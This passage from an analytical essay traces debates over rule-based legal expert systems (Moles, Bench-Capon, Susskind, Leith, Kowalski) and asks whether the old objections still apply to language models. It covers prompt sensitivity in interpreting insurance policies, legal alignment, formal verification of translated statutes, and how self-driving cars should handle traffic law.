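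In his second reply, he showed that a rule-based program could represent even an extreme form of Moles's position, in which a judge may award a benefit however he likes. He then added conditions.

| Version | The benefit is awarded if |
|---|---|
| Free discretion | the claimant seems deserving to the judge who is deciding the claim |
| Discretion within fixed conditions | the claimant is over 65, lives in the UK, and seems deserving to that judge |
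| Every condition needs the judge's assent | the judge holds that the claimant is a certain age, holds that this age is over 65, holds that the claimant lives in the UK, and finds the claimant deserving |

In each version, a second rule denies the benefit if the program cannot prove these conditions, which puts the burden of proof on the claimant. The rules have to identify the judge because only that judge's opinion counts.

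The second version raises the case that would trouble Moles, in which a claimant is 55 but the judge thinks she ought to have the money. Bench-Capon suggests that the judge might treat her as 65 because of poor health or a hard life. The third version allows for this by using the age the judge attributes to her, so that even "over 65" becomes something a judge holds. Bench-Capon thought writing all this out might be needlessly complicated, because trained users could bear it in mind.

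Bench-Capon also showed how to add expertise to the program. If every widow so far has been found deserving, the program can include a rule that widows seem deserving. But this rule only generalises from past cases, and no judge has to follow it, so the program must flag it as different from a rule in the statute. He wanted the output laid out as an argument, following a scheme by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, so that a user could see what backed each step and reject it. A judge could then use the program to make each decision, an adviser to predict what the judge will decide, and an advocate to try to persuade the judge.

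He suspected that part of the quarrel was over the word "rule". A program uses the rule "X is a bachelor if X is male and unmarried" only to draw a conclusion. The rule doesn't oblige any unmarried man to be a bachelor. He compared such a program to a matchstick model of St Paul's Cathedral. That the real cathedral is made of something else is a criticism of the model only if somebody uses it to study how the cathedral would burn.

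This refutes the claim that writing rules in a program commits the programmer to a mechanical view of law. But the third version has a problem. Suppose the judge holds that the claimant is 55, admits that 55 is not over 65, and wants to pay her anyway because refusing would be cruel. The program still refuses the benefit. Bench-Capon would answer that accepting a rule is itself a fresh legal decision in every case, so the judge may reject the rule as well. But if judges can do that, the program can conclude only that the benefit is payable if the judge awards it, which is the first version again. How far the rules determine the outcome therefore depends on how often officials feel free to set a condition aside. Officials in a benefits office presumably almost never set aside an age limit. Moles's account is more plausible for appeals on novel points, which are a small part of a benefits system's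 decisions.

Bench-Capon concluded that Moles's arguments worked only against "naive rule based systems, used naively", and conceded that they "may be fair" against the original nationality program. The concession is about half right. Sergot and colleagues described their purpose as applying rules "mechanically to individual cases", and their program output "I can confirm that Peter is a British citizen" without indicating whose judgement that was. But it also gave qualified answers where the Act was vague, and users could ask to see its proof.

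### Susskind's limits

Richard Susskind came to expert systems from law and looked to legal theory to justify building them. In his 1987 book *Expert Systems in Law*, he concluded that legal philosophy put no obstacle in the way of rule-based systems "of limited scope". *Artificial Intelligence, Expert Systems and Law*, a paper based on a report he wrote in January 1990, set out the limits. The user should be a lawyer or legally informed. The system should serve as an "intelligent assistant" and not replace an expert. It can solve problems only by legal rules, because it cannot reason from principle, policy or purpose.

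Richard Ennals, in *Book Reviews*, welcomed the 1987 book as the end of a "dialogue of the deaf" about logic and law. He had worked under Kowalski and was hardly neutral, but he agreed with Leith that the logic programmers lacked legal knowledge. He also thought Leith had misunderstood what they were trying to do. Ennals added that any field looks easier to turn into rules when seen from outside.

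Bench-Capon was less sure that legal theory had helped. Susskind listed eleven ways in which it had guided his work, from choosing software to identifying the users. Bench-Capon thought the resulting advice was sensible but could have been reached by common sense. To show that theory made a difference, someone would have to rebuild an existing system under its guidance and compare the two systems.

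Susskind's limits answer much of what Leith and Moles said about law, but they also shrink the market for expert systems. Part of the appeal of these systems had been cheap advice for people who could not afford a lawyer. Leith recalls that this hope faded quickly, partly because sellers feared liability for bad advice. The remaining users were experts, who have the least need of a program that lists the rules.

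### Were the systems used?

Susskind's best-known program was the Latent Damage System, which he wrote with Phillip Capper, a lawyer who had once been a programmer. It dealt with claims over damage that stays hidden at first, an area that Leith says is governed by six pages of dense legislation. In *Latent Damage Law* (1988), Capper and Susskind offered the program to the profession as two floppy disks and a hardback book. Unlike most of its rivals, it was available for lawyers to buy, but that does not show how many of them used it on a real case. Leith counts it among the failures but gives no figures for its use.

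His evidence on other systems is more specific. CASE, a program by David Bainbridge to help magistrates with sentencing, never got past demonstrations. Leith thinks Bainbridge was wrong to assume that technical law was what magistrates found difficult. The famous early systems outside law did no better. MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics, performed well in the laboratory but was not used on hospital wards. Prospector, a program for mineral exploration, became known as a hundred-million-dollar success, but its developers wrote to a journal in 1985 that the story had "no factual basis". The team behind Dendral, a chemistry program, suggested that silence from users was partly a sign that it worked.

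Writers with different loyalties from Leith's also reported limited success in law. Susskind, who advocated the technology and consulted on it, reported in 1990 that returns on investment had so far been low, except for document modelling systems in the United States, which assemble a customised document from a user's answers. Aikenhead (2001), in *Legal knowledge-based systems*, a Durham doctoral thesis, found that automating the application of law had "proved elusive" and proposed building systems to support legal work instead. Neither counted users, but Susskind had good reason to report success, so his admission carries more weight than Leith's verdict.

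The exception matters because Leith and Susskind define "expert system" differently. Susskind includes document modelling, checklists for auditing compliance, and guides that take a user through a procedure. Leith says that systems promoted as working are usually little more than "a list of boxes to tick", and he calls the British health service's online questionnaire a decision tree, at best distantly related to an expert system. His definition excludes programs that succeed by being simple, which makes failure nearly certain. The field had at least one commercial success by 1990 if Susskind's definition is used instead. A procedural guide would also provide something close to what Leith's barristers said they valued most.

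Lawyers' disuse of these systems does not show that law is not a set of rules either. MYCIN failed on the wards, although Leith accepts that it could help choose a drug within its small area. Edward Shortliffe, one of its developers, attributed much of the failure to doctors being free to decide how they worked and ignoring a tool that did not fit. If systems for doctors failed for that reason, systems for lawyers could have too, whether or not law is a set of rules. Susskind predicted in 1990 that many future systems would fail because the organisations they were built for would not absorb them.

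### Kowalski and Sergot respond

The dispute reached the *Guardian* in 1987, with an article about logic and law in March and a reply from Kowalski in April. In his memoir, Kowalski mentions a letter to the newspaper but gives a different reason for it: some critics had called the group racist, assuming that the government had paid for the nationality project to further its policies. Sergot answered Leith in a 2002 portrait of Kowalski. By Leith's account, Sergot found him wrong on most or all counts. Leith replied that Sergot had left out what happened to logic programming afterwards.

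He had in mind Kowalski's statement in January 2001 that logic programmers had "failed to live up to some of our most ambitious promises". In particular, they had not persuaded programmers to give up conventional languages. Kowalski added that if logic programming were as good as they had believed, it would by then have held the place that Java did.

Leith reads this as a late admission that he had been right. It does concede that the group oversold its method, but the promises were about computing in general, and Java won for reasons other than how well it represented statutes. Kowalski (2001), in *Is Logic Really Dead or Only Just Sleeping?*, describes a wider retreat in the same year. Researchers were turning to methods that imitate the nervous systems of animals and people, and both logic and logic programming seemed to be dying. Logic programming survived within AI and Law. Kowalski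 wrote in a 2018 conference presentation that it had arguably been the field's dominant way of representing legal documents since the nationality program, and Morris (2020), in *Spreadsheets for Legal Reasoning*, still argued for its "continued promise". Its popularity among researchers does not contradict anything Leith said about lawyers.

Kowalski's own example of practical success comes from public health. Each year a working group of the World Health Organization and UNICEF uses national reports and surveys, which often conflict, to estimate how many infants in each country have been immunised. In 2009 a member asked Kowalski to help state the group's informal rules more exactly. Running the rules on a computer was not a major aim, but the group has used the resulting Prolog program since 2010. The program records the argument for every estimate, and when a government or an expert makes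 a convincing objection, the group can change the rule. To work this way, a court or a benefits office would also need the authority to change its rules, which usually only a legislature or a higher court has.

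## Whether the objections reach systems that read law in ordinary language

When Leith and Moles attacked legal expert systems in the 1980s, a computer could apply a statute only after somebody had rewritten it as formal rules. Two later techniques removed that requirement. Machine learning programs find statistical patterns in examples, such as past judgments. Language models learn from enormous collections of text to predict how a passage continues. Users can give a language model a statute and an account of the facts in ordinary English and get back an answer with reasons.

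Two of the older objections therefore no longer apply. The first was the labour of translating law into rules. Fariba Sadri needed a summer to turn 50 pages of the British Nationality Act into rules, which a language model does not need. The second was the gap between legal terms and everyday descriptions. For the household-duties test, someone would have had to enter into a rule-based program whether Catherine Thompson could perform her duties, whereas a language model can start from the fact that she had lost an arm and took a whole day to do the ironing.

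The drawback of this convenience is that a language model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer, whereas the nationality program could print the proof behind its answer. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, note that methods for tracing a model's reasoning are often unreliable. Good writing can also hide legal errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports how language models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears public procurement disputes. On the written test, every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, although the models could consult precedents and the human candidates could not. Some answers cited statutes that do not exist or applied real ones to points they did not concern. The examiners still thought the style and language exceptionally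 good.

### Past cases and the next one

Around 2019 Bench-Capon argued that machine learning would not displace the older methods for deciding cases. A learning program looks for what past decisions have in common. A court deciding a new case makes a rule meant to govern later cases too. The rule should fit the precedents, but the court may draw a new distinction or respond to a change in social values. The rule a program derives from past cases may therefore differ from the one the court applies.

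Bench-Capon's main example was a program by Aletras and colleagues that predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 79 per cent accuracy. Its only explanation was a list of the most heavily weighted words, which for one topic included "court", "January" and "September". Bench-Capon objected that no legal system would knowingly get a fifth of its cases wrong, and that no lawyer would accept such a list as an argument. He also warned that past decisions are often mistaken. A British parliamentary committee had reported an error rate of 50 per cent for one disability benefit, and a program trained on those decisions would learn the errors.

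This argument is strong against a program that only predicts who wins, but weaker against a language model, which can work from the words of a rule as well as from past results. Given the 1978 regulation, a model can set out the commissioners' reading even if all 60,000 earlier decisions took the other one. It can also propose a new distinction and argue for it. Bench-Capon found it hard to see how learning algorithms could produce such arguments, but language models now can.

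But a model that can state both readings still has no way to establish which one the tribunal should adopt. Caputo (2026) makes a similar point in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, though he is much more hopeful about the technology. He compares a model's training data to a judge's precedents and observes that precedents may support several rules equally well. The judge then chooses between them by considering justice, policy or principle. Caputo sees AI alignment, the effort to make models act on human values, as an attempt to give models principles for making such choices. If alignment succeeds, a model will have better grounds for choosing, but a litigant could still ask why its choice should count.

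### Trampolines and a bath full of paint

Some American judges have consulted language models about the meaning of disputed words. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, one question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping" under a contractor's insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom asked models for the word's ordinary meaning and argued in a concurring opinion that their training data, which ranges from novels to comment threads, lets them predict how ordinary people use words.

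*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this argument on 138 hypothetical insurance disputes. Earlier researchers had asked more than 1,300 Americans about the same disputes and collected about 30 answers for each. Purushothama and colleagues gave 15 models every dispute in nine wordings. One wording asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", and another offered "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed, or disagreed, that the policyholder was covered or not covered.

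All nine wordings produced the same answer in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. That figure makes the best model look worse than it was. The table groups and counts disputes by how many of the nine wordings gave the model's more frequent answer.

| Wordings in agreement | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 of 9 | 63 | 2 |
| 7 of 9 | 57 | 78 |
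| 6 of 9 | 9 | 33 |
| 5 of 9 | 4 | 25 |

GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. One wording required the model to say whether it disagreed that somebody was *not* covered, which confuses people too, and the human participants never saw all nine versions, so the experiment cannot show that people would have been more consistent. But the awkward wordings don't explain all of the model's inconsistency. Even without the four most disruptive ones, its answers to the other five agreed in only a third of cases.

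Other experiments support this. Purushothama and colleagues report that Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five interpretive questions and found that several models' answers varied considerably with the wording. Waldon and others showed in two scenarios that small edits to a question could steer the answer. A litigant could therefore try different wordings until a model gave the answer he wanted.

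Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, offer some contrary evidence from general benchmarks. They found that performance varied much less between prompts when a language model did the grading, and they suggest that rigid scoring causes much of the apparent instability. This explanation fits the insurance experiment poorly, because the questions in that experiment had only two possible answers and the researchers compared their scoring method with answers they had read by hand.

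With the plainest wording, GPT-4's output predicted the majority human view in 83 per cent of the disputes. Answering "covered" every time would have scored 61 per cent. The 83 per cent is slightly inflated, because the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off between the model's "yes" and "no". In one dispute, an artist fills a bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers "escape of water". Only 17 per cent of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4's probability of answering "covered" was 85 percentage points higher than its probability of answering "not covered". Such probabilities measure how strongly a model favours a word, so a judge should not treat them as the chance that the answer is right.

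GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the experiment left out models trained to reason step by step, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It is still good evidence against Newsom's argument that reading a vast amount of text is enough. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude that language models are "not yet fit" for use in judicial chambers, which leaves open that better models might be.

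A model that agreed perfectly with the public about what words mean would still settle only some disputes. Even if everyone agreed that a child's electric car is a vehicle in ordinary speech, Hart's question about whether to let it into the park would remain. If people split evenly over whether a word applies, it has no single ordinary meaning in that case, and an accurate model's output would reflect the split.

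### Legal alignment and the authority to choose

In January 2026, Kolt and colleagues surveyed a field they call legal alignment, which uses law and legal methods of interpretation to guide how AI systems behave. For example, an AI agent building a website might have to respect copyright. A model might use lawyers' methods to interpret its developer's instructions. Developers might also borrow from agency law, which limits what an employee may do on an employer's behalf.

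The authors accept that law is often indeterminate and contested, and that this hampered earlier efforts to computerize it. They reply that all rules and instructions written in natural language have the same problem, including the principles that AI companies write for their own models. OpenAI's guidance on how to "uphold fairness", for instance, consists of a few short scenarios. Law at least has precedents, canons of interpretation, and rules about who may change the rules.

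This is a good reply to anyone who would replace law with a company's principles, which are no clearer and have less public authority. It does not answer Hart. In one of the survey's examples, a system told to "respect privacy" is asked to identify the owners of anonymous accounts from public information. The survey suggests that the system should examine similar cases and consider the instruction's purpose. That would help, but canons themselves need interpreting, and purposes can conflict, as they did in *Pierson v Post*. When a court resolves such a conflict, its decision binds the parties, who may be able to appeal. A model's decision is neither binding nor open to appeal unless some institution adopts it.

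Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) concentrate on this loss in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. Ambiguity collapse happens when a model settles on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the people who would ordinarily argue about it. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts", which a state law had prohibited. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick a meaning to be useful. They worry that one model's choice spreads to many users, and that nobody has to justify it or hear an appeal. A more accurate model would not remove that worry. The school district could partly address it by reviewing the list, adopting it as its own decision and hearing complaints from parents.

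Changes in the law are partly a technical problem. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, note that a court must apply the version in force when the events happened, and that transitional provisions can bring parts of an Act into force at different times. A model may have learned an old version, but its developer can connect it to a database of current statutes, which is far less work than revising hundreds of hand-written rules. Changes made by courts are harder to handle. In September 1978 the commissioners changed the interpretation of the household-duties test without changing its wording, so an up-to-date copy of the regulation would not have shown the new interpretation.

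Linna and Linna add that a judge is not allowed to refuse to decide a case because the law is unclear. A model that explains both readings of the household-duties test without choosing between them is useful to a judge, but the judge still has to decide which reading applies.

### Formalizing only part of the law

Some researchers want to keep the certainty of formal rules and have language models do the translation. In the design that Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose, a model translates legal text into a formal language, and a separate program called a verifier accepts or rejects the result. Their language extends Catala, a programming language for statutes, in which a rule consists of a general case and a list of exceptions. It works as follows:

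- If exactly one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result.
- If two or more apply, it reports a conflict.
- If none applies and the general condition is true, it returns the general result.
- If none applies and the general condition is false, it returns "empty".

A conflict tells the user that the statute may be ambiguous, and "empty" points to a possible gap. Negation as failure gives neither warning.

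In this design, the verifier guarantees that an answer about a filing deadline or a tax bill follows from the formalized rules. For a question such as whether conduct was reasonable, it checks only that the argument covers every required step and that each deduction is valid. In the household-duties test, it could confirm that an argument addressed the word "substantial", but arguments for either reading would pass.

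Translation is the weak point. Heydari and Leowald write that the verifier checks the translation too, but its checks concern form, such as whether two rules conflict, so a well-formed rule that misstates the statute could pass them all. They cite a test in which 88.8 per cent of GPT-4.1's output on French tax law was valid Catala code, but that figure measures syntax, not whether the code matched the law.

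In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) asked GPT-4 to translate four legal statements into a formal language. Three of the translations ran and looked plausible but encoded the wrong rule. Two of them imposed a duty on the wrong people, and one measured a distance with the wrong geometry. Four attempts by an old model are weak evidence of how often this happens, but a check of form can miss such errors. Wiles recommends formalizing only the law that can be formalized and ought to be executable, and points to tax software as the example to follow because its inputs are mostly numbers and its reasoning is mostly arithmetic.

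Heydari and Leowald expect the open-textured part of law to shrink as precedents accumulate. They rely on a theory by the philosopher John Horty, in which each decision ranks the reasons on either side. Suppose a court holds that a moped is a vehicle because its speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. A later court must treat a fast motorized scooter as a vehicle. It must not treat a child's tricycle as one, because only the recreational reason applies. An ambulance raises a reason that no court has weighed, so the next court is free to decide either way. Horty's theory explains well how precedent narrows choice, but it doesn't follow that the choices will run out, because new inventions and circumstances keep raising new reasons.

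### A stopped van and no one to ask

Researchers in AI and Law have usually dealt with open texture by leaving the doubtful question to a person, such as the nationality program's user or the judge in Bench-Capon's 1994 design. An AI agent acting alone has nobody in that role. Prakken examined this difficulty in 2017 in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*. He had earlier defended argumentation models against Berman and Hafner, but he thought such models would probably be of little use to a self-driving car. The car has no opponent to argue with, and it needs one usable conclusion about how to drive, often within moments.

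One of Prakken's examples is a vehicle standing still on a stretch of road where changing lanes is forbidden. He describes passing it as illegal but socially acceptable, though his account of Dutch law suggests that even the illegality is open to argument. The detailed traffic rules are regulations, and a higher-ranking statute forbids drivers to endanger or impede traffic. Prakken reads the statute as creating an exception wherever obeying a regulation would do either. If nothing is coming the other way, whether a car may pass could therefore depend on whether waiting behind the vehicle would "impede" traffic.

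The car can refuse to pass the van and wait behind it. The law regulates waiting too, even though it looks like the cautious choice. Police in California stopped a Google car that was driving at 24 miles per hour in a 35 mph zone with a long queue behind it. Google had limited the car's speed for safety, but the police judged that it was breaking a rule against impeding traffic. Waiting behind the van does little harm if its driver returns within a minute, but it could do a great deal if the van has broken down and an ambulance is in the queue.

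A stationary car has time to consult someone, unlike a car that is about to hit a cyclist. Kolt and colleagues note that agency law sometimes obliges an agent to seek clarification. *A Normative Systems Perspective on Autonomous Systems* argues that automated vehicles require meaningful human control, so that society can assign responsibility for them. But the value of asking depends on who answers. The passenger may be a child, or asleep. A remote operator could judge whether passing is safe and take responsibility for it, but could not make it lawful, and an operator who is as unsure about the law as the car can offer only a second opinion on it. A police officer at the roadside could make it lawful, because Dutch law ranks an officer's instructions above signs and rules.

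**Deciding.** The car can pass when the road is clear. Prakken compares three ways of building a car that makes such decisions lawfully:

| Approach | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Designers guarantee lawful behaviour in advance | They cannot foresee every situation |
| The car reasons from formal rules | It cannot recognise an exception that nobody programmed |
| The car learns from many examples | Testing cannot guarantee that it will behave lawfully |

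Adding a language model could help with the second weakness, since the model might identify a broken-down van as a reason for an exception, but it would not give the car authority to make one. The manufacturer's software may also repeat a misjudgement of the law in every car that runs it, whereas a human driver who misjudges the law crosses one line.

Prakken would prefer government and industry, perhaps with insurers, to agree on standards. If a vehicle has been stationary for a minute and the view ahead is clear, a standard might allow a car to pass it at walking pace. The standard would not have to define "impede", because a car needs only a policy that keeps it within the law. Hart would have recognised this as settling future cases "in the dark", and some will turn out badly. But a standard has an identifiable author, who can amend it when they do. A car could then wait for a minute,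 contact a remote operator, and pass under the published standard if no answer came. A court could see from the car's log who had made each choice.
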